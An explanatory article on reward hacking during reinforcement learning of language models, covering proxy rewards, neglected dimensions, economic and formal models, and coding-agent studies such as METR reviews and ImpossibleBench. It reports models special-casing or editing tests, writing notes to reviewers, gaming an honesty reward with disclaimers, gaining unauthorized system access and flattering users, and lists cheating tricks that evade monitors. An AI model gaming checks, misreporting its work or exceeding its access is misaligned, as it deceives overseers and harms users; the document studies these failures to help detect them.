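# Optimization gains on behavior dimensions that human auditors never inspect

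## What does it mean for a behavior dimension to go uninspected?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving each of its outputs a numerical score and making outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after a model has learned to write from a large body of text. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that turns inputs into actions or text. When a task has a checkable answer, a program can supply the score by running tests or comparing numbers. For open-ended tasks, a second language model often scores the output using a written list of criteria called a rubric. The program or model that supplies the score is called the judge.

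A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, might be asked to fix a bug in a software project. Its judge scores whether the project's tests pass afterwards and whether the agent explains the fix clearly. Each of these is a dimension, a property of behavior that can be better or worse. Other dimensions go uninspected. Nobody checks whether the agent special-cases the tests, which means writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected values. Nor does anyone check whether it deletes a file the user still needs or sends data over the network from a process that keeps no log. Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4, in a passage copied into a forum post by Taucher (2025), lists special-casing as an example of reward hacking because it satisfies the rules of the task but defeats their purpose.

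The arithmetic of the score shows how such behavior slips through. In the scheme that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, every criterion k has a weight wₖ, and the judge returns a verdict gₖ of 1 (met) or 0 (not met). When all criteria name something desirable, the reward is

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

which lies between 0 and 1. Give the tests a weight of 3 and the explanation a weight of 1. A patch that passes the tests with a muddled explanation earns 0.75, and one that passes with a clear explanation earns 1. A special-cased patch with a clear explanation also earns 1. A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several answers to the same prompt and shifts the policy toward those that scored above the others. If an honest patch and a special-cased patch both score 1, the update has no reason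 to prefer the honest one. If the honest attempts mostly fail, the update favors special-casing, although no criterion mentions it.

The score is therefore a proxy reward, which stands in for the quality that people want. According to Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with exams. Marks normally track what students know, but students under enough pressure may cheat, which raises their marks without adding to their knowledge. By the same logic, training a reinforcement learning system on a proxy should improve the real objective at first and, past some point, damage it. Karwowski and colleagues found such a reversal in 19.3 percent of their experiments in small artificial environments.

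### What an audit can change

Training produces far more outputs than people can read, so developers add audits, in which people check a sample of the policy's behavior separately from the judge's routine scoring. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes sessions, informally called "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk with each new model before launch. Audits can also happen during training. Developers pause training against the judge and save a copy of the policy (a checkpoint), auditors examine some of its behavior, and training resumes with or without changes.

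Auditors' findings can change the policy in four ways: developers can alter the reward, rewrite the rubric, replace or retrain the judge, or choose a different checkpoint to continue from or release. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview and returned to an earlier checkpoint, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where no prompt had mentioned a reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic also changed the training environments (the tasks and their scoring) to keep the model from relearning these habits.

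Removing a source of reward can reduce performance on other dimensions. In the safety report on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic traces some of Opus 4.7's dishonesty to training in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. The company dropped that training for Opus 4.8. In a simulated retail business, the new model no longer showed the same misconduct, but it earned less because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated less well.

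Choosing among checkpoints is a milder intervention because it leaves the reward unchanged. But a team that always releases the checkpoint with the best audit results still selects for the audited dimensions with each release.

An audit that changes none of these things puts no pressure on the policy, whatever the auditors saw. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it because the automated evaluations looked good and a small trial group of users liked it, then began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The testers were right, but their concerns changed nothing before the launch. Anthropic describes a similar failure, in which its automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers in some cases dismissed the flags as false positives,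 and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

Developers may also want to audit a dimension without letting the results affect training. A held-out dimension is one that auditors measure but deliberately keep out of every training decision. It is useful because training puts no pressure on the policy to score well on it, so the measurements are less distorted.

### How a dimension escapes inspection

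In the simplest case, the rubric omits the dimension. A judge can see special-cased code, for example, but has no instruction to look for it. OpenAI's flattery problem arose from this kind of omission. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its published principles for model behavior discouraged flattery, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked it and the instructions for hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it. A long rubric reduces the problem but does not remove it. Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 on 15 dimensions drawn from its constitution, the document that sets out the values and behavior it intends for Claude, and noted that these dimensions do not cover the constitution exhaustively.

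No record exists of the network call in the running example, which is a different reason for a behavior to go uninspected. Adding the criterion "makes no outside connections" would help little, because a judge or auditor would find no connection in the agent's transcript and would probably mark the criterion as met. The remedy is better recording, since a record kept by the machine can show actions that the model's own account omits. Anthropic's list of the security measures it took in 2026 includes wider monitoring of the host machines themselves, to make unexpected behavior on its infrastructure visible as it happens.

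A behavior can also go uninspected because nobody reads the record of it. Suppose the system logs every file deletion, and the auditors would object to a bad one, but they read only a few transcripts. If one run in a thousand contains a harmful deletion and the auditors read 200 runs at random, the chance that they see none is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82 percent. Anthropic acknowledged a gap of this kind in its pre-release evaluations after finding three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations on a third party's infrastructure. It had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but in general it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. Auditors can narrow this gap by reading more transcripts or choosing them better, but a longer rubric doesn't help because it applies only to the transcripts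 they read.

### Missing criteria and misapplied ones

A judge can also inspect a dimension poorly even though it is in the rubric. Suppose the rubric for the bug fix requires the agent to explain what caused the bug and why the patch removes it. The agent explains only the cause, but the judge gives full credit. The rubric was adequate, and the judge misapplied it. By contrast, a special-cased patch would earn full credit even from a judge who applied the rubric perfectly.

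Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the judge used in training marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all disagreed. In 36.0 percent of them, the answer had met only part of a compound criterion, as in the example above. In 34.6 percent, the judge had credited something the answer didn't state, and in the remaining 29.4 percent it had accepted a related concept or a loosely matching topic. The weaker of their two training judges made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, with nearly the same split among the three types. Better judges therefore reduce these errors, but the stronger judge still made them throughout training.

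Two comparisons help show whether the fault lies with the judge or the rubric. Stronger judges can apply the same rubric to the same outputs, and where they withdraw credit, the original judge probably misapplied a criterion. Equally strong judges can then compare whole outputs for overall quality without a rubric (rubric-free judging). If they prefer the output that the rubric ranks lower, the rubric probably leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues observed this disagreement even with their stronger training judge. Neither comparison is conclusive by itself, because the reference models may share blind spots with the judge under test. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth.

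### Neglect, exploitation and drift

Behavior on an uninspected dimension may stay the same or even improve during training. If it gets worse, the right fix depends on the cause.

Neglect is a decline that comes from effort going elsewhere. The coding agent has a limited number of steps, and training rewards it for using them on the tests and the explanation, so it stops clearing away its temporary files. Exploitation is a decline that itself raises the proxy reward. The agent deletes a test file that kept failing, and its score goes up because the remaining tests pass. Drift is a change that reward pressure doesn't cause. Each training update alters many of the network's parameters at once, so the agent's handling of files may shift as a by-product, even though the shift doesn't raise the score or result from competition for effort.

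A single dimension can show all of these, so the behavior alone does not identify the cause. Deleting a file may be exploitation in one run and carelessness in another. One useful test is to undo only the flaw and score the output again. If restoring a deleted test file makes the tests fail and lowers the score, the deletion was raising the reward. If restoring a deleted configuration file that no test touches leaves the score unchanged, exploitation is ruled out in that run, and neglect and drift remain possible.

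Exploitation leaves a statistical trace over a whole training run. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made it visible by planting a known bias in a judge, adding 0.5 to the ordinary score whenever an output contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They tracked the score with and without this bonus, and dated the start of the hacking to the step when the gap between the two had widened and the feature had become common among high-scoring outputs. In six of eight pairings of bias and dataset, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell.

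A comparison run without the bonus for self-praise shows how much of the damage the bias caused. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it. On Arena-Hard, a general test of chat ability, the policy's score fell from 10.3 to 8.5 after training on a different dataset, again without the bonus. The planted bias cannot explain that drop, but neglect, drift, an unplanted bias in the judge, or noise could.

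To separate neglect from drift, one can train a second copy of the policy with randomly assigned scores, which cannot direct effort toward the scored dimensions because they carry no information about which outputs are good. If a decline is just as large under random scores, it is drift. If it appears only under the real scores, it depends on what the reward favors, and neglect is the likelier explanation if the undo test has already ruled out exploitation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) includes a small comparison of this kind. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on logic puzzles with rewards for correct answers, it used code less often in its reasoning, although nobody scored code use. Random rewards caused no significant decline in code use, so drift is a poor explanation for the change.

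The random-score run needs care because random rewards can change a policy substantially. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. With one set of answers, the later checkpoint started at 13.5 percent accuracy on arithmetic problems and reached 80.0 percent in its best run, but its average gain was only 4.5 percentage points. The earlier checkpoint started at 2.5 percent and never finished above 9.5 percent. The prompts also mattered. Another checkpoint stayed near its initial accuracy of 20.5 percent when the prompt was only random tokens, but its best run reached 68.5 percent when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem around those tokens. A fair control must therefore start from the same checkpoint as the real run, use the same prompts, and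 cover many random seeds, since one lucky or unlucky run could be mistaken for a real effect.

Researchers disagree about why random rewards have such effects. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, lists three possible explanations: clipping, a limit on the size of each update that may amplify whatever the policy already tends to do; test problems the model had already seen in earlier training; and the strength of the starting model. The evidence on clipping is mixed. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the successful runs converged to roughly 70 percent accuracy whether clipping was strong or weak, while other runs didn't improve at all. Researchers can still compare the real run with the random one before settling this question, because any bias in the algorithm affects both runs. The difference between them still reflects, at least roughly, the effect of the information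 in the reward.

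## Why would optimizing what is inspected change what is not?

The theory of neglect is older, because employers faced the problem long before anyone trained a language model. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied employers who want several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example was the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in order to drill the basic skills on the tests.

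In a simple version of the model, a teacher divides her effort between basic skills (task 1) and higher-order thinking (task 2). The school can measure only task 1, and it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate α for each unit of measured achievement. If the tests measure basic skills without error, the best bonus rate for the school is

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the school of a little more effort on each task. C₂₂ is the rate at which further effort on task 2 becomes more costly to the teacher as she does more of task 2, and C₁₂ is the rate at which it becomes more costly as she does more of task 1.

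When B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1 and the tasks do not affect each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the best rate is 1. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and a value of 0.5 lowers the best rate to 0.5 because the bonus pulls effort away from thinking skills. If teaching one makes it easier to teach the other, C₁₂ is negative, and a value of −0.5 raises the best rate to 1.5 because the bonus promotes both.

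When a worker's hours are fully interchangeable between tasks, the best bonus can be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose client can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail, and finds the job worthless without some of these unmeasured qualities. Any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to spend all his effort on it, so the client does better with a fixed wage. The proof assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the client asks.

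A developer cannot copy the fixed wage, because training has nothing to reinforce if every output earns the same score. Two of the paper's other ideas transfer more easily. An employer can restrict competing activities instead of paying for the neglected one, and a developer could similarly cut off a coding agent's network access. An employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and a developer could likewise hand the cleanup to a separate agent whose reward does not depend on the tests.

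### What happens to the dimensions a reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) applies the same reasoning to an AI agent that changes the world. In the paper's model, people care about L dimensions of the world, but the designer can include only J < L of them in the proxy reward. Each dimension has a minimum value. Raising any dimension uses more of a limited resource, so they cannot all rise together.

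By their Theorem 1, if the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every unnamed dimension is at its floor there. Suppose one of them were still above its floor. The agent could lower it slightly, which would free some of the resource without changing the proxy reward. It could then use the freed resource to improve a named dimension and raise the proxy reward, so the optimization would not have finished. The argument holds for any optimization method, however much people care about the unnamed dimension.

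Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimized the proxy, total value rose for a while and then fell quickly, as it did with every other pair of dimensions. If no value can go below zero, the best state has 5 on each dimension, for a total of 20. The state that maximizes the proxy has about 7.1 on each of the two included dimensions and 0 on the others, for a total of about 14.1.

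Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than any chosen level of value. The second is that at least one unnamed dimension has a low enough minimum. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds these conditions both too weak and too strong.

They are too weak because the lower limit may not be low. Neth gives an example with two dimensions, happiness (x) and beauty (y), where true value is their sum, neither can go below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness produces about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is an improvement for a world that started with 2 of each and a loss for one that started with 3 of each. The conditions are too strong because they exclude every measure of value that has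 a lower limit, although a proxy can plainly do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance, which requires that some unnamed dimension is currently above its floor and that every achievable state with that dimension at its floor is worse than the current state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than before. For the coding agent in the previous section, the condition plausibly holds for keeping the user's files intact, since no set of passing tests makes up for losing them all. It is doubtful for clearing away temporary files, because most users would accept some clutter in exchange for working code. Neither theorem gives the speed of the decline, so a policy whose training stops early may never come near the floor.

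One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to make the agent hold every unnamed dimension constant. Any gain in a suitably designed proxy is then a gain in true value, but the agent has to protect many things that nobody has listed for it.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, a person checks the state of the world and either gives the agent a new proxy or switches it off. The person should name the dimensions with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where a unit of the resource adds the most true value. In the recommendation example, a dimension with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), which is 0.25 at a value of 2 and about 0.06 at a value of 8. The designers would therefore name the two lowest dimensions and choose again as these rise.

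This works only if the agent moves slowly between reviews and is efficient, meaning that it lowers unnamed dimensions only as far as gains in the named ones require. Without the efficiency assumption, the agent might ruin an unnamed dimension for a trivial gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Neth objects that the remedy also requires people to measure every dimension, at least in principle, and to know how much each contributes to true value. If they could do that, they would have little need for a proxy. He suggests the more modest rule of stopping when things start getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. Even this requires people to notice the decline, which may come late or have another cause.

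### A worked example of neglect

In Theorem 1, the agent has no concern for anything outside the proxy. A language model usually begins reinforcement learning with habits that the current reward does not pay for, such as tidying up after itself. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a preprint, describe a policy that partly follows the score and partly keeps to what people want. Each dimension i has a weight wᵢ that expresses its value to people, and each inspected dimension also has a weight rᵢ in the reward. The policy then behaves according to effective weights:

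- for an inspected dimension, λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
- for an uninspected dimension, (1 − λ)wᵢ

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the score, rather than people's own priorities, drives the policy's behavior. The policy divides a fixed amount of effort among the dimensions to maximize the weighted sum of its results. Each further unit of effort on a dimension adds less than the one before.

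Wang and Huang define the distortion index, Dᵢ, as a dimension's effective weight divided by its true weight. It equals 1 − λ for every uninspected dimension and 1 − λ plus a positive amount for every inspected one. Their Proposition 1 follows from this gap. Compared with the division of effort that would be best for people, the policy puts less effort into uninspected dimensions (or the same, if the best division puts none there), and true value is lower.

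Suppose people value four dimensions equally, each with a weight of 1, and the judge inspects two of them, each with a reward weight of 1. Let λ be 0.8, the effort budget 100, and the result on each dimension the square root of the effort spent on it. The effective weight is then 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 for each inspected dimension and 0.2 for each of the others. The policy does best by dividing effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, which are 1 and 0.04. The four squares add up to 2.08, so each inspected dimension gets 100/2.08, or about 48.1 units of effort, and each uninspected one gets about 1.9.

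The ideal division gives 25 units to each dimension, with a result of 5 on each and a total of 20. Against that ideal, the inspected total rises from 10 to about 13.9 and true value falls to about 16.6. A judge who sees only the inspected half would record an improvement of 39 percent, although true value is 17 percent lower. The outcome depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Effort on each inspected dimension | Effort on each uninspected dimension | Inspected total | True value |
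|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 12.6 | 19.0 |
| 0.8 | 48.1 | 1.9 | 13.9 | 16.6 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The last row, where the policy follows only the score, matches the recommendation system. The two problems are the same, because square-root returns on a budget of 100 mean that the squares of the results can add up to at most 100.

When λ is 0.8, inspecting a third dimension raises true value from 16.6 to about 18.4. But effort on the one uninspected dimension drops from 1.9 to 1.3, because it now competes with three rewarded dimensions instead of two. When λ is 0.5, inspecting the third dimension adds only about 0.4 to true value. Wang and Huang describe wider inspection and a lower λ as complements, meaning that each makes the other more worthwhile. In this example they are substitutes, because extra inspection adds more when λ is higher and the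 policy gives less weight to what people want.

The example also shows that Wang and Huang misread their index. They claim that when an inspected dimension has an index below 1, the policy puts too little effort into it. But if the two reward weights are lowered from 1 to 0.9, the index of each inspected dimension falls to 0.92, and the policy still puts about 47.7 units into each, nearly twice the ideal 25. A dimension's index matters relative to those of the other dimensions, not relative to 1. The index also can't show auditors which uninspected dimension to check first, because it is the same for all of them.

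Wang and Huang use an "as if" model, which is common in economics. It requires only that the policy behave as though it calculated effective weights, whether or not a language model actually does so. They suggest estimating λ by comparing how a policy behaves with and without evaluation, but leave experiments to future work. The value of 0.8 used here is therefore illustrative, not measured.

### How a rare shortcut becomes common

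If a flaw raises the score, training makes it more frequent, even when the honest alternative would have taken no more work. Exploitation can therefore occur even when dimensions do not compete for effort.

The size of the effect follows from a standard formula. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from a reference policy, typically a frozen copy saved before this stage of training. The usual penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Training then aims to maximize the average reward minus this penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation of the best policy for this goal. Setting the derivative to zero for each output y, under the constraint that the probabilities add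 up to 1, gives

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + constant

where π is the trained policy, π₀ is the reference policy and R is the reward. In other words, π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β). The result is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived versions of it in 2005 and 2007, according to the history in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

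For any two outputs, the formula multiplies their original odds by exp(difference in reward/β). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, uses this ratio to explain reward hacking. The ratio does not include true quality, so if the proxy ranks the worse of two images higher, training shifts probability toward the worse one.

Suppose the coding agent special-cases the tests in 1 percent of its attempts, and that doing so earns 0.25 more reward than an honest attempt. The odds of this shortcut start at 1 to 99. With β at 0.05, training multiplies them by exp(0.25/0.05), or about 148, which raises them to about 1.5 to 1. The agent then takes the shortcut about 60 percent of the time. With a stronger penalty (β = 0.1), the share would be only 11 percent. With a weaker one (β = 0.025), it would be over 99 percent.

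The final rate also depends on the starting rate. A shortcut that the reference policy takes once in 10,000 attempts would reach only about 1.5 percent at a β of 0.05, and one that it never takes would stay at zero. Auditors who read a few hundred outputs before training could easily miss a behavior that later becomes common.

The formula also shows when an uninspected dimension should stay as it was. If two outputs earn the same reward, their odds relative to each other do not change. For example, if a careless deletion has no effect on the score, the ratio of careless outputs to otherwise identical careful ones stays the same. An uninspected dimension therefore gets worse only if it is connected to the score, through exploitation or neglect. The formula covers neglect because outputs that use steps for cleanup instead of scored work earn less reward and become rarer.

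Real training may not reach this optimum, and the path it takes can affect the result. Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, which lets the policy move further. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows mathematically that k rounds of this have the same end point as a single round with β divided by k. For the coding agent, two rounds at β = 0.05 would take the shortcut from 1 percent to 60 percent and then to over 99 percent. In the paper's experiments, resetting the reference and lowering β did lead to similar proxy reward. But true reward was significantly higher with the resets, so two runs with similar proxy reward can do different amounts of damage. The formula cannot explain this difference.

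*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a training run on grade-school math problems in which the policy exploited the reward with hardly any competition for effort. The reward combined correctness of the final answer with diversity among the responses. The policy learned to solve the problem first, securing the reward for correctness, and then add random or irrelevant text to make its responses more diverse. The reward did not depend on whether this added text was relevant. The researchers then multiplied the diversity score by a measure of how similar the response was to the question. The policy still added random text, but now with a superficial connection to the question. The problem did not occur when a reward model scored the whole response.

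### When neglect does not follow

The models of neglect apply only when dimensions share a budget. For a language model, that budget might be the length of its answer, the number of steps in a task or the computation available for a response. Tidying up fits because it uses steps. But an agent usually saves no steps by changing a file it could have left alone or by sending data over the network. The proof of Theorem 1 fails for dimensions that measure this kind of restraint, because lowering them frees no budget for the others. If they get worse during training, exploitation or drift is a more likely cause than neglect.

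Training can also, in effect, enlarge the effort budget, because a more capable policy may get more done in the same number of steps. In the four-dimension example, the ideal total of 20 is a standard of comparison, not necessarily the policy's starting point. If λ stays at 0.8, raising the budget from 100 to about 144 is enough to bring true value up to 20. Users might then find the trained policy at least as good overall as an ideally balanced one with the old budget. Each uninspected dimension would still get only 2.8 units of effort, and raising that to 25 would take a budget of 1,300. Overall satisfaction is therefore a poor test for neglect, because large gains on the inspected dimensions can hide it.

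The effect weakens further when dimensions improve together. For example, careful reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, even if the judge scores only accuracy. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula recommends a larger bonus in this case. Wang and Huang accept that such spillovers reduce neglect, but argue that neglect persists as long as some uninspected dimension is imperfectly correlated with all the inspected ones.

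A modified example shows that this is not always true. Each uninspected dimension is now paired with an inspected one, and every unit of effort on the inspected dimension also counts as a fifth of a unit on its partner. At a λ of 0.8, the policy puts its whole budget into the inspected dimensions. The result on each uninspected dimension is about 3.2, compared with 1.4 without the spillover and 4.7 under the ideal division, so the uninspected dimensions are still neglected, but less severely. If the spillover is half a unit instead, the policy again puts everything into the inspected dimensions, but this is also the best division for people because that effort does so much for both. The distortion disappears, although direct effort could still improve the uninspected dimensions separately.

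This should reassure an auditor only to the extent that the connection survives training. Neth points out that optimization can break a correlation between two dimensions. A clear explanation of a bug fix may normally indicate that the agent understood the bug, but once clarity earns reward, the agent may learn to write clear explanations of fixes it has not understood. Training can't break the spillover in the example because it is a fixed fact about effort. If the two qualities only tended to occur together in the outputs people saw, training could separate them.

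### Do more tools mean less coverage?

Wang and Huang make a further claim about agents that use tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or a database. As the number of tools grows, they argue, the share of dimensions that evaluators cover falls toward zero. Each tool brings at least one new dimension, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact brings another, such as whether the agent passes the output of one properly to the other. With T tools there are T(T − 1)/2 pairs. If a constant share α of them interact, the number of dimensions is at least

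N = T + α × T(T − 1)/2

which grows roughly with the square of T. Each check costs at least some fixed amount to build and maintain. If the budget for evaluation grows more slowly than the square of T, the checks fall further and further behind.

The conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that α stays constant. Suppose evaluators can run only two checks per tool. The table compares two systems, one where a third of all pairs of tools interact and one where each tool interacts with three others, no matter how many tools there are.

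| Tools | Dimensions checked | Dimensions if a third of pairs interact | Share covered | Dimensions if each tool interacts with three others | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 25 | 80% | 25 | 80% |
| 40 | 80 | 300 | 27% | 100 | 80% |
| 100 | 200 | 1,750 | 11% | 250 | 80% |

The two systems are identical at ten tools, but as more are added, coverage collapses in one and does not change in the other. Wang and Huang defend their assumption by comparing tools to the modules of a large software project, where the channels of communication grow with the square of the number of modules. They also argue that combining tools would offer no advantage if none of them interacted. That argument rules out a share of zero, but not a share that shrinks as tools are added. An agent with a calendar, a compiler and a hundred other tools may rarely need to combine most of them. But tools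 that write to the same file system can interfere with each other even if the agent never combines them on purpose.

The assumption of a fixed cost per check is weaker than it looks, because one check can cover many pairs. Comparing the file system before and after a task would reveal an unwanted deletion whichever tools had caused it. Wang and Huang consider a similar objection, that a single judge could cover every interaction by scoring the whole run. They reply that one score gives the policy only one dimension of feedback. But the reward in reinforcement learning is normally a single number, even when it sums up a long rubric. If that number exactly tracked true value, the policy would gain nothing by neglecting any dimension. The incentive on each dimension depends on whether changes there affect the score. A judge of whole runs may well miss some changes for the reasons in the previous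 section, such as missing records or careless judging, but not because it returns only one number.

The share of dimensions covered is also an awkward measure of risk. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the number of dimensions depends on how finely an analyst divides quality. Splitting one dimension into ten can lower the share without any change in the agent. The share also gives trivial and dangerous interactions equal weight, so 11 percent coverage could be adequate if it included everything likely to cause serious harm.

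Wang and Huang propose an experiment that would avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers would give the same base model toolsets of different sizes and measure its quality on held-out dimensions. If the claim is right, that quality should fall as the toolset grows. A fair version would also have to keep the tasks equally difficult, since an agent with more tools to choose from might do worse for reasons unrelated to the reward.

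## How does this appear in agents' code, side effects and unlogged tool calls?

Researchers usually find neglected or exploited dimensions of an agent's work by assessing the same run twice, first with the automatic check that decides whether the agent succeeded, and then with a slower or broader assessment, such as an expert's review. The gap between the two results indicates how much the automatic check misses, but not why. An agent may write poor code because its training rewarded only passing tests, or it may have written equally poor code before that training. To tell which, researchers would have to measure the missed dimension at several checkpoints of one training run, or train copies of one checkpoint on different rewards.

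### Code that passes its tests

A test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It doesn't check how the code behaves on other inputs, or whether another programmer could read and maintain the code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) shows how much tests can miss. METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed those programmers' tests in 38 percent (±19 points) of its attempts. METR's researchers then read 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged without changes.

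Four of the 15 patches had passed every test. The main function worked in three of them. However, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and three broke the project's formatting or typing rules. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time a typical task had taken its human author. The agent never saw the tests in advance, and METR found no code special-cased to pass them, so these were ordinary shortcomings.

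The flaws were about as common in the patches that failed the tests. Documentation fell short in 75 percent of the four passing patches and 89 percent of the failing ones, though four patches are too few for a reliable comparison. If test results really are so weakly related to documentation quality, a reward based on them would not directly push the agent to write better or worse documentation. Documentation could still get worse through neglect if writing it used up steps that the agent needed for the code.

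METR (2026) repeated the exercise in March with four maintainers of three open-source projects. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source software, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models' approval rates were still about 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

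Even accepted human code failed this review almost a third of the time, so a rejection alone doesn't indicate bad training. The agents also had only one attempt, while human programmers normally revise their work after feedback. METR did help the agents by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests. It also removed leftover debugging files by hand before the review, because nobody had told the agents to delete them. That was fair, but it means the study can't show whether agents neglect to clean up after themselves.

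Some patches were rejected only because they were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the original problem, so the tests had missed faults in the dimension they were meant to check.

If training on tests were making code worse in other ways, the gap between test scores and maintainers' approval might grow as test scores rise. METR found that test scores improved about 9.6 points a year faster than approval, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When it counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in core functionality, while the later change from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. Successive models differ in much more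 than their rewards, so even a clear trend would not isolate the effect of training on tests.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write them to check one specific change, so they may reject other valid solutions. METR checked 27 issues for this problem and found it in only one. But when it occurs during training, a valid solution gets no reward, and the test may favor code that fits its accidental details.

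### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Ordinary benchmarks make special-casing hard to count because special-cased and real solutions both pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests so that they contradict the written task. In one problem, which asks the agent for a function that counts certain integers, it changes an expected result from 2 to 3, so a correct function fails. In a second version of each task, it keeps the original test and adds another that contradicts it.

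The instructions told the agent to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it found a faulty test, so any pass meant the agent had cheated. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers also ran the known correct solution and an empty one against the altered tests, and dropped any test that either passed.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and on 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9 percent of short, single-file problems with one altered result.

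The simplest way for agents to cheat was to edit the tests. They also special-cased the test inputs, wrote functions that gave a different answer on a later call, and returned objects that count as equal to anything. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of their successful cheats. OpenAI's models used the four methods more evenly.

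An edited test is the easiest of these methods to spot, because comparing the test files before and after the run reveals it. The other tricks are inside the solution, so someone has to read it to find them. Write-protecting the tests worked particularly well with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing them, but special-casing was still possible. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also reduced the number of tasks solved on the original benchmark. Language models acting as monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the short problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on the more realistic SWE-bench tasks.

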